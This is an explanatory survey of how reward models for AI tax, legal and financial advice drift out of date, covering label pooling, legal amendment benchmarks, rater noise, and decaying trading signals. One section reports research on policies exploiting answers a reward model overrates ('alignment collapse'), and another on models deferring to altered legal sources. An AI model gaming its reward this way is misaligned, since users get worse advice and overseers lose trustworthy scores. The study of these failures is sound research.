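If the standard changes, pooling old labels may do harm. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 labels a round on whether to claim for a home battery. In the first three rounds, 90% of the labels favour claiming. The legislature then excludes batteries, and in the fourth round only 10% do. Even so, 70% of the pooled labels still favour claiming. If the policy starts out undecided and β is 0.5, training on the pooled labels makes it recommend claiming 84% of the time. Training on the latest batch alone would reduce that to about 1%. If later rounds looked like the fourth, the pooled share would not fall below half until the seventh. This is an inference from the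 arithmetic, since Wolf and colleagues did not test a change in the standard.

A theoretical result that favours pooling has the same weakness. Farina and Perdomo point out that retraining on the whole history is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex, so their stability guarantee for random mixtures of models applies to it. They also give an algorithm for the log loss of linear models, which should cover a Bradley-Terry reward model if the developer trains only its final layer. But the guarantee is about average loss over all rounds. In the battery example, three of the four rounds come from before the amendment, so a mixture could do well on the combined record and still give bad advice today.

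### When retraining reinforces errors

Retraining can make a reward model worse even when the rater doesn't change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop in which the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. Those answers then dominate the next training set, and retraining on them reinforces the errors. The researchers call this "alignment collapse".

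They trace it to something that ordinary policy training ignores. Each answer earns a score now, but it also becomes training data and so affects future scores. A policy that took this into account would maximise

current score + the answer's effect on scores after retraining

Under squared error, and with some simplifications, the second term for a single answer is

−(score − true quality) × (how easily training on that answer changes its score)

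The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds a term to the policy's objective. The term lowers the reward for an overrated answer, and lowers it most where retraining would easily correct the score.

They first tested it in a simulation where they knew the true quality of every answer. The reward model was a small neural network, retrained repeatedly on a rolling set of 50 recent examples. The ordinary policy approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the foresighted policy reached it and stayed. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality. This fits the earlier argument that changing answers do less damage when the reward model can reproduce the raters' judgements everywhere.

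A test with a language model of about a billion parameters gave more modest results. The researchers ran 500 rounds with a second, fixed model as the rater, and then a separate model judged answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. The foresighted policy won 440 comparisons with the ordinary one, lost 256 and tied 121. However, that version calculated the correction from the rater's true preferences, which a developer wouldn't have for every new answer. A practical version, which estimated the errors from the change between successive reward models, won 242, lost 201 and tied 374.

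The practical version relies on the scores of overrated answers falling after retraining. When the standard moves towards the advice, those scores may not fall. In the broadband example, new labels would match the old score, so the estimated error would be close to zero. The method would therefore probably not detect entrenchment, though Gauthier and colleagues did not study a rater whose judgements change.

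### Models that train on their own answers

Both experiments also left out changes in who uses the assistant. If an assistant serves one group badly, people in that group may stop asking it questions, and the next model then learns less about them. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this effect with that of training each new model on the previous model's answers.

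Wang and colleagues had no access to real user data from deployed systems, so they imposed the change in users themselves. In a news-writing task, they reduced one group's share of the training data from 40% to 22% over three generations of models. They compared retraining the original model each time with continuing to train the latest one, and ran three tasks:

- **News:** continuing left-leaning and right-leaning articles, with the right-leaning group favoured.
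- **Writing preferences:** creative and factual tasks, with the factual group favoured.
- **Mathematics:** easy school problems and hard olympiad problems, with the easy group favoured.

The first two tasks measured preference bias, the model's tendency to favour one group's kind of content, and it rose in both. With Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier labelled 56% of news continuations right-leaning at the start. This share rose to 71% when the researchers kept training the latest model on its own text, but only to 60% when they used articles written by people and changed the groups in the same way. When they retrained the original model each time, the share rose to 65% with the model's own text and 61% with human text.

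In mathematics, disparate bias, the difference in accuracy between easy and hard problems, fell. Overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller gap was hardly an improvement.

The change in users may have contributed little to the rise in preference bias. In another news experiment with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74% when one user group shrank and to 75% when the groups stayed the same size. At least in that run, training the model on its own output seems to have been the main cause.

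The proposed remedy is to generate several answers to each prompt and keep those that score best on quality and on similarity to the human original, while taking more examples from the shrinking group. This reduced bias the most on the news task. On the writing task, keeping all the earlier data worked better, because the earliest data came from people and limited the influence of the model's own output. The choice is harder in law, because the labels that raters gave before the assistant existed are free of its influence but also the most likely to be out of date.

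It is unclear how far these results apply to reward models. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models to imitate selected answers, with no learned reward model. In a smaller test, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Bias didn't rise, and when they kept training the latest model, the right-leaning share went from 63% to 61% and writing quality improved. They built the pairs using a measure of writing quality, so this test also provides little evidence about human raters whose views change.

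### When the policy changes its own rewards

A developer could also train a policy directly on outcomes, such as whether the tax office accepts a claim. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies policies that immediately change both the rewards for their actions and what happens next. For example, if a tax assistant led to more claims, the chances of acceptance and of an audit might both change.

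They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the number of situations and actions is finite, the environment responds smoothly, and the developer adds a strong enough penalty on concentrating on a few situations and actions. The strength of the penalty, λ, must satisfy

λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)^4

where S is the number of situations, ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and of what happens next, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each later step relative to the one before.

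This condition is very demanding. With ten situations, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and no effect on what happens next, λ must exceed about 76,000. If each reward is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh it and the policy would hardly respond to rewards. As with the penalty in RLHF, the guarantee comes from making the policy less responsive.

Much weaker penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues simulated an agent moving through a grid while other agents could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly but not when they responded abruptly. Even with smooth responses, it failed to converge if λ was too small.

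For a language model, every partial answer is a separate situation, so S is far too large for the formula to be useful. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to large problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a set of features. When the developer has only samples of behaviour, the proof also requires the deployed policy to try enough of the relevant actions. An assistant that almost always recommends claiming would produce little evidence about the alternatives. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) proves convergence with a comparable penalty when the environment takes time to respond.

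*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows in a small simulation that a stable policy can still be a bad one. The policy chose among four actions, and the reward for each action was the probability that the policy would choose it. The policy started by choosing each action 25% of the time, so all four earned the same reward, 0.25, and repeated retraining left the policy unchanged. A policy that always chose the same action would have earned 1. An algorithm that accounted for the policy's effect on its own rewards found a better policy than the starting one.

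The reward in this simulation works like advice that becomes right because many people follow it. Any of the four actions could earn the full reward if the policy always chose it. If tax advice worked the same way, a developer seeking the performatively optimal policy would gain by promoting a single reading of the law, but any reading could earn the same reward.

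## How fast laws and human judgements move away from old labels

A reward model can also become wrong without the policy influencing anyone. In 2014 the Thai Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not inherit her sister's old-age payment from the social security fund, because the law did not include siblings among the relatives who could receive it. A 2015 amendment added them. Labels from 2014 would still teach a reward model to prefer the answer that a sibling cannot inherit the payment, which is now wrong for new claims.

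*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested language models on 1,670 questions from Thai court cases and measured how often the law behind a decision changes.

### How much of the law changes

Of 156,650 decisions by four Thai courts, 79,394 (50.7%) cited at least one provision that later legislation had amended or repealed by 1 September 2026. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016. AI advice could have caused few of these changes, so nearly all of them are drift from outside causes.

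The researchers' earlier test set, NitiBench, seems to have aged much more slowly. Its 3,729 questions on civil and commercial law are based on the statutes of 2024, and two years later only 2.3% of its citations were out of date.

Both figures can be true. The first covers up to nine decades and the second covers two years. The first also counts a whole decision as changed if any one of its citations has changed, while the second counts citations one by one. Suppose 2.3% of citations go out of date every two years, and each decision has three citations that change independently. Then

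share of decisions affected after t years = 1 − 0.977^(3t/2)

This gives 7% after two years, 29% after ten and 50% after twenty.

Real decisions aged faster than the formula predicts. Among those from the 2010s, half had a cited section rewritten within five years, whereas the formula gives 16%. One likely reason is that courts also cite laws that change more often than the civil code. Legislators had amended 72% of the sections cited in NitiBench's tax questions at least once, compared with 25% in its civil and commercial set. None of the tax citations was out of date after two years, but only because NitiBench excluded tax rulings from before 2021 and any that didn't match the latest tax code. That left 50 questions. A developer who discards old tax labels would likewise end up with a smaller but more up-to-date set.

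An old benchmark can also hide a reward model's decay. If both reflect the same repealed rule, the measured error stays low. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Of these, 44 cite statutes in at least some of their reference answers, but only 10 date every question and 9 record which version of the statute applies. The researchers report that none grades a model on the version. That seems slightly too harsh, because their list includes a German and a Chinese benchmark, both described below, that do.

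### What the wrong version costs

Amending a law doesn't always change the answer in a case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open-weight language models the facts of each case and the sections of law that the court had applied. In one run the models read the wording in force on the day of the decision, and in another the current wording. A panel of three language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examination's marking scheme.

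| What happened to the law after the decision | Questions | Points lost by reading today's text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Only the wording changed | 331 | 0.00 |
| The rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| The law was repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Counting amended sections overstates how many old labels have become wrong, because some amendments change only the wording. This was the case for 44% of the questions whose law had been amended. For example, an amendment to the divorce law replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in the rule that property is divided equally, which left the answer the same.

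A small edit to a law can reverse the answer to a legal question. An amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", and some buyers lost their protection because their cases fell under Section 114. Edits that changed a rule tended to be larger, but large edits that changed only the wording had almost no effect on whether old labels were still correct. A developer therefore can't rely on the amount of changed text to decide which labels to replace.

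Most of the lost points came from worse reasoning, not wrong verdicts. When the law had been amended, the models agreed with the court 59.2% of the time when given the right text and 57.6% when given today's text. For repealed law, the figures were 58.4% and 53.9%. An outcome reward model that checks only the verdict would miss most of this loss. A grader that checks section numbers would also miss it, because the models mostly still cited the right sections. Where the rule had changed, their citation accuracy fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

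These losses are only a rough guide to how a reward model decays, because the experiment applied new law to old cases, while an ageing reward model applies old law to new ones. The comparison is weakest for repealed law, where the models in the experiment had no current text to read. A reward model trained on old labels would instead favour the repealed rule, and confidently applying a wrong rule may do more harm than having no rule.

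### Language models and the date of the law

A developer who uses a prompted language model as the grader has no old labels to replace, but the model's training data cover the law only up to a cutoff date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, measured what happens after that date. They had a language model draft 697 questions on six German statutes, and legal experts accepted 312.

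Of the questions, 115 depended on amendments that took effect after November 2024, too late to be in the training data of the two models tested. One question is whether a tenant can object to an eviction notice by email. Tenants have been able to do so since January 2025, but before then they had to sign a letter.

The models answered from memory, with web search, or with retrieval filtered by date. The filtered system works in four steps:

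1. It extracts the date of the events from the question.
2. It removes every version of a provision that was not in force on that date.
3. The model names the statute that applies, and the system finds the relevant sections, either by similarity of meaning or through the table of contents.
4. The model answers with the full text of those sections in front of it.

A separate language model graded the answers. The table shows the share that received full marks on each criterion, with a range where the two ways of finding sections gave different results.

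| | From memory | Web search | Date-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1: outcome | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.1: version of the law | 14% | 17% | 73–75% |
| ChatGPT-5.1: reasoning | 0% | 3% | 46–50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: outcome | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: version of the law | 5% | 56% | 70–71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7: reasoning | 0% | 17% | 50–51% |

The outcome scores from memory overstate how much the models know, because many of the questions are yes-or-no and a model can guess the answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer from memory, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined only 22 times in 115.

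It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the date filter and how much from giving the models any statute text at all. Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but they give no figures.

Newer models retain far more law from training. On the held-out questions in NitiBench+, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 without search and 7.78 when it could search the law in force. New amendments remain a problem because a model's training can't include laws that parliament passed afterwards.

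A grader can also be too up to date, because lawsuits and tax audits concern past events and the right answer often depends on an older version of the law. The other 197 German questions were of this kind. Three newer models got the outcome right on 26–50% of them from memory and on 39–81% with filtered retrieval. Prior and colleagues also tested for a bias towards recent law by comparing questions about events before and after October 2014. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, where scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the recent questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps because search engines favour current pages.

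Stronger evidence of this bias comes from China, which replaced several older statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of them governed by the old statutes. They gave nine models samples of these cases, asked which provisions applied, and scored the share of provisions that matched the court's in both content and version. All nine scored above 70% on cases under the new code and below 25% on cases under the old law.

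When Huang and colleagues showed the models a single provision and asked whether it came from the new code or an older statute, the models were right at least 88% of the time. Most also answered general questions about which law applies when. But the models didn't apply this knowledge to actual cases. A hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 13% to about 50%, but left Claude Opus 4.6 at around 10%.

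A grader with this bias would mark down correct advice about a 2023 tax return if the rule changed in 2025. An old label may still be right for an old question, but it becomes harmful when the training example doesn't show which date it applies to, as in the Chinese legal reward models described earlier.

A grader can't be relied on to remember when laws changed. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date, and the best was right only 61% of the time. Models did much better when they only had to say whether a named version was in force on a given date, with the best reaching 93%, though guessing would give about 50% on that task. These results suggest giving the grader the dated text.

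### Graders with an incomplete record

Supplying the text means someone has to keep the record of amendments complete. In the test by Shah and colleagues described earlier, gaps in the record made all four AI judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, miss outdated citations that they had caught from summaries of the old and new standards alone. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

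| Judge | Documents alone | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the same two documents each time. In nearly every miss they raised no objection, so the outdated answer would have earned full marks in training. They still missed most of the citations when Shah and colleagues changed the record's wording from "in force", which was false, to "no replacement recorded", which was true.

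The warning that the record might omit replacements helped three of the judges a great deal, but it also brought back wrongful rejections. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected none of 48 valid older standards with the incomplete record alone, but 8 when the warning was added, the same number as with no record. The judges seem to have stopped relying on even the correct parts of the record.

Statutes could be harder, because Shah and colleagues tested only standards that a single new document had replaced in full, and a legislature often changes one sentence of a long act. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in how models handle European Union law. The researchers gave models legal sources with altered details, such as the date a rule took effect. The models tended to follow the altered sources over what they had learned in training, and larger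 models did so more. The study tested question answering, not grading, but a grader would also need to avoid relying on altered sources.

### Changes of mind and noise

Where the law is unsettled, the standard is the judgement of qualified people. No register records how that judgement changes, so a developer can only find out by asking people again and comparing their answers.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

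On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice was difficult. Simple models fitted to each person's answers in each session agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew.

Keswani and colleagues found that participants whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot were harder to predict than those for whom both stayed steady. A preference model trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, and a language model trained on everyone's choices had an error rate 5 points higher. When they trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error for the unstable group rose significantly over time in three of four cases.

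That rise is the more interesting result, because random mistakes at a constant rate make a person harder to predict but shouldn't make the error grow. It suggests that people either changed their views or became more careless, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone. For example, some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should use their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Reasons might be easier to collect in tax than in ethics, since an adviser who has changed their mind can often point to a new ruling.

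Repeating questions after a short gap at least gives an estimate of the noise. Suppose raters contradict themselves on 10% of questions when asked twice in a day and on 18% when asked again a year later. If a share c of their preferences has really reversed, and the noise has stayed the same, then

0.18 = 0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × c

so c is 0.10. This estimates how many preferences have changed but not which ones.

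Real changes in judgement are harder to detect when raters are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. At that level of consistency, a real reversal of 10% of preferences would raise the rate of contradiction from 32% to 35.6%. The study had 75 repeated comparisons, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points, so a test of that size would probably miss the change.

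The noise also doesn't reliably cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent raters lean in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful prompts changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. If the share of such raters changes from year to year, the labels could appear to drift even though nobody has changed their mind.

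*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the standard training method treats all disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. If advisers favoured a claim last year and oppose it now, a reward model trained on both sets of labels learns that the profession is divided, not that its view has changed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that developers also usually collect feedback during the conversation, before the person has seen the results of the advice. For example, a taxpayer may like an answer in April but regret following it after an audit.

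The kidney study covers days rather than years, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so it provides little evidence about how fast tax advisers or lawyers change their views. Professionals who can look up the law may be more consistent, at least where the law is clear.

### Tracking the same models over time

No published study appears to have tracked a deployed reward model's error against fresh labels over months or years. That error can't be inferred from how often statutes change, because many questions to a tax assistant involve no amended rule, while a new rule may prompt a large share of the questions in the year it takes effect.

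The closest long-run evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chat assistants and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that did not change during that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

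People seem to have become harder to please. The trend persisted when Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time, and new voters in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than new voters in 2023 had been.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. It had fallen during 2023, but there were few votes in those months.

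This difference matters for how developers collect labels. An outcome reward model trained on "acceptable" and "not acceptable" labels would have become too lenient within a year. A Bradley-Terry model depends only on the gap between two scores, so it doesn't change if people raise their expectations of both answers equally.

The data don't show drift that came purely from outside. Chen and colleagues think that better AI models raised people's expectations, and the models on the site did improve steadily over the period. But anything else that grew at the same pace would fit equally well, and voters may have just learned to spot more mistakes. The rise came from outside any single unchanged model, but for the AI industry as a whole it was probably a performative shift.

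Comparing answers would give much less protection in law, because an amendment can change which answer is better, while rising expectations make both look worse. After Thailand added siblings to its list, a rater comparing "yes" with "no" on a new claim would have to reverse the earlier choice.

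## Financial advice that changes the prices it predicts

A share price can change with every trade, unlike a tax rule, which can stay the same for years while millions of people follow advice about it. If an assistant correctly advises buying an underpriced share, each person who follows the advice pushes the price up, until the share is no longer underpriced and the advice is wrong.

### How followers use up a return

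Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, describe a market with two kinds of trader. Attentive traders quickly understand most of what company news means, while inattentive traders understand part of it and catch up later. The share price is a weighted average of their valuations. A simplified example with invented figures shows what happens when an AI assistant enters this market:

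1. A company's shares trade at $100 when it announces news that makes them worth $103. Attentive traders value them at $103 and inattentive traders at $101. With equal weights, the shares open at $102.
2. The inattentive traders catch up during the day, and the price reaches $103. Anyone who bought at the opening has earned 0.98%.
3. A developer labels the advice to buy as correct and trains a reward model on many such cases. The assistant then recommends buying whenever similar news appears.
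4. Its users now value such shares at $103 too, which raises the weight of that valuation to 90%. After the next announcement of this kind, the shares open at $102.80.
5. Buying at the opening now earns only 0.19%. A user who pays 0.20% in trading costs loses money.

The assistant interpreted the news correctly both times. A reward model trained to recognise good news would still be accurate, but one trained on past returns has become less accurate because its labels come from a market in which fewer people followed the signal.

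Retraining on the new returns would teach the reward model that the signal no longer earns a return. If the assistant then stopped recommending it, the gap could reopen, as in the deduction model with negative feedback. But the return is unlikely to settle at exactly zero. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, cites a paradox from the economists Grossman and Stiglitz. If prices already reflected all information, nobody would have a reason to pay to gather it.

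### What happened to published trading signals

Finance journals were giving investors signals long before AI assistants did. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tracked 97 predictors from 80 studies. Each was a company characteristic, such as size or recent share returns, that seemed to forecast later returns. For most predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks that looked best and selling short the fifth that looked worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

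| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.58% | |
| After those data end, before publication | 56 months | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from comparing each predictor with its own earlier returns, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.

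The middle period helps separate two explanations. Researchers who search through enough data will find some patterns that exist only by chance, and these should weaken as soon as the original data end. If investors learn about a real pattern from the journal, it should weaken further after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline in the middle period as the most that data mining can explain, because traders who saw early drafts may have caused some of it. They attribute at least the remaining 32 percentage points to publication.

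Trading records support this. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks that the predictors selected, and short sellers focused more on the ones that looked worst. Returns also stayed higher where exploiting the pattern was risky or expensive.

The decline took several years. Monthly returns were a little over 0.2 percentage points below their original level in the first two years after publication, and about 0.4 points below it in the third and fourth. A reward model trained on the original returns would have had much of its eventual error in the first two years, and the rest would have developed later.

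### Data mining, cheaper trading and faster prices

The strongest evidence that data mining explains the decline in returns comes from signals that no journal had published. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that looked statistically significant in the same periods as 200 published predictors. After those periods, the mined ratios kept 51% of their original return and the published predictors kept 53%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the published predictors should have declined more than the mined ratios.

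The patterns don't appear to have been flukes, which would have disappeared in 1981. The kinds of ratio that looked most significant in data from 1963 to 1980 kept their full return, on average, from 1981 to 2004, then earned only about 40% of it. The mined ratios covered many of the same themes as published research, such as company investment and share issues, so investors who traded on the published versions may have eroded the returns on the mined ones as well.

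Another possible cause is cheaper trading. In 2001 American stock exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which lowered trading costs. Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What Drives Anomaly Decay?*, studied why predictors' average monthly return fell from a peak of 1.6% around 2000 to 0.3% two decades later. They attribute 61% of the fall to the switch to cents, 11% to publication and 28% to general changes in the market.

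These shares depend on the baseline. Brogaard and colleagues estimate that publication lowered monthly returns by 0.14 percentage points, which is 11% of the fall from the peak but 23% of the 0.60% that the predictors earned on average in the original studies. Their regression also includes a separate average for each calendar year, so the estimate for decimal pricing seems to rest on comparing the first months of 2001 with the rest of that year. When McLean and Pontiff removed effects common to all predictors in a given month, they still found a 53% fall after publication.

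Cheaper trading can't remove a return by itself, because someone still has to trade on the signal. *Have Capital Market Anomalies Attenuated in the Recent Era of High Liquidity* reports that returns roughly halved after decimal pricing, and links the decline to hedge fund assets, short selling and turnover. If cheaper trading would have led other investors to use the signal even without an AI assistant's advice, the decline is outside drift and not an effect of that advice.

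The timing of price changes gives better evidence that investors learn from research. In *Publication Effect*, Ivković and Zekhnini (2026) used 34 predictors based on company accounts to study share prices around the day each company released its figures. Before the research on a predictor was published, prices moved slowly in the direction it indicated. After publication, most of the movement came within a few days of the company's release. This matches step 4 of the example, where the price rises before most followers can buy.

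Data mining can't easily explain this, because a spurious signal should produce no reaction. But not every reaction became stronger, and some reversed. The change in reaction to each predictor had a correlation of 0.8 with how well it forecast a company's later earnings. Investors seem to have learned which signals contained real information about a business.

The predictors forecast earnings just as accurately after publication as before. A reward model that scored analyses on their earnings forecasts would therefore have stayed accurate, while one that scored them on trading returns would have become less accurate.

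The size of the effect is uncertain. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how far predictors' risk-adjusted returns fell. Either more trading on published signals or more data mining in later research could explain that pattern. Overfitting, trading by followers and lower costs probably all contributed.

### A trading strategy based on GPT-4

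Lopez-Lira and Tang (last revised October 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could trade on company news. They used about 159,000 headlines on 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the period covered by the model's training data. The prompt asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. When the insurer Cigna stopped pursuing its rival Humana, a commercial sentiment score for Humana was positive. GPT-4 rated the news negative for Humana because its shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would pay.

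For overnight news, the strategy bought shares with good ratings at the next opening, sold short those with bad ratings, and closed its positions at the end of the day. GPT-4 was very good at judging the news. A portfolio built on its ratings would have gained from the price jump at the opening on 93% of days, but nobody who waited for the news could have earned that gain. Trading from the opening to the end of the day was profitable on 58% of days and returned an average of 0.34% a day before costs.

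Investors often judge such a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its return with its risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe investment) / standard deviation of returns

Multiplying a daily ratio by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives the annual ratio. The strategy's annual ratio was 2.97 over the whole period, but it fell steadily. The standard errors below are rough estimates, calculated as 1 divided by the square root of the number of years.

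| Period | Annual Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors' growing use of language models reduced the return, as their theory predicts. But more than half of the fall, 2.86 of 5.32 points, came between late 2021 and 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so neither can explain that part of the fall.

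Professional investors had other AI tools before then. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which short sellers' trades already matched AI ratings of news before ChatGPT's release, possibly from as early as 2010. Small investors' trades began to match them almost immediately afterwards, and the match weakened during ChatGPT outages. But tools that professionals had used for a decade don't obviously explain a sudden fall in 2022. Hedge funds' use of generative AI came too late to explain it, since *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dates the sharp rise in that use to after ChatGPT's launch.

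The later decline fits the adoption explanation better, but it could be due to chance. The ratio fell by 2.46 between 2022 and early 2024, with a standard error of about 1.8. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive and mention changing market conditions as another possible cause.

Some investors still profited. Sheng and colleagues first estimated that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned an extra 3–5% a year, and a later version of their paper, *Generative AI and Asset Management*, lowered the estimate to 2–4%. They found no significant gain for other kinds of fund. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, found that frozen versions of ChatGPT could still extract, from old public text, information associated with later share returns.

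Trading costs can make the same advice right for one investor and wrong for another. The GPT-4 strategy traded about 190% of its value each day, so a cost of 0.20% per round trip would take about 0.38% a day, which is more than the strategy earned. A reward model trained on returns before costs would give high scores to advice that lost money for many ordinary investors, even if nobody else followed it.

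A developer could try to keep up by retraining on recent returns. Lopez-Lira and Tang did this with two simpler models, which they retrained every month on the latest six months of data. On overnight news, the better one had a Sharpe ratio of 2.53, compared with 2.97 for GPT-4, which had no training on returns. On news released during trading hours, which had a quarter as much data, its ratio dropped to 1.71, while GPT-4's was 2.63. Lopez-Lira and Tang think the simpler models had too little data.

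### Trading when ChatGPT is unavailable

*Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports that nearly half of the 2,175 small investors it surveyed were using generative AI by 2024. Outages of these tools show how trading changes when such investors suddenly lose access.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. Two articles from their university give different figures for the fall, about 10% in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and about 6% in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Chong adds that the marked decline began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to analyse information rather than to place orders.

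*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves. For each of 2,340 stocks that these investors traded actively, it compares five-minute periods during ChatGPT outages with the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

| | Cheng and colleagues | He |
|---|---|---|
| Outages | 8, from February to August 2023 | 21, in 2023 and 2024 |
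| Investors | All, with larger effects among institutions | Retail investors |
| Trading volume in outages | About 6% or 10% lower | Retail volume 5.6% lower |
| Effect of trades on prices in outages | Smaller | 15% smaller |
| Volatility in outages | Lower | 9% lower |
| Conclusion about AI use | Makes prices more informative in the long run | Makes retail investors overreact together |

He calls ChatGPT a "belief homogenizer". During its outages, measures of disagreement among investors in the same stock rose, and stocks moved together less. The strongest common pattern in share price movements explained 17.0% of their variation in normal times and 11.4% during outages.

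Market-level volatility was 27.5% lower during outages. This kind of volatility affects all stocks together, so investors can't avoid it by holding many different ones. Firm-specific volatility was 12.1% lower, but it fell more in absolute terms because it was much larger to begin with.

The two studies have mostly the same findings about what happens during an outage, but their interpretations differ. Cheng and colleagues interpret the smaller price movements as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. He interprets them as a sign that investors were no longer making the same mistakes at the same time. Either explanation would produce less trading and calmer prices, so the outages alone can't settle the question.

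Later price movements are more informative, because moves that reflect real information should last, while moves caused by overreaction should reverse. When ChatGPT was available, heavy retail selling tended to precede a further price fall over about the next 15 minutes, then a recovery over several days. This pattern disappeared during outages. Retail buying showed no clear reversal, so He's evidence of overreaction applies mainly to selling.

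The period over which a developer measures success could therefore determine what a reward model learns. Advice to sell would be rewarded if labels were based on the next 15 minutes, partly because other users were selling too, but the same advice would count as a mistake over the next three days.

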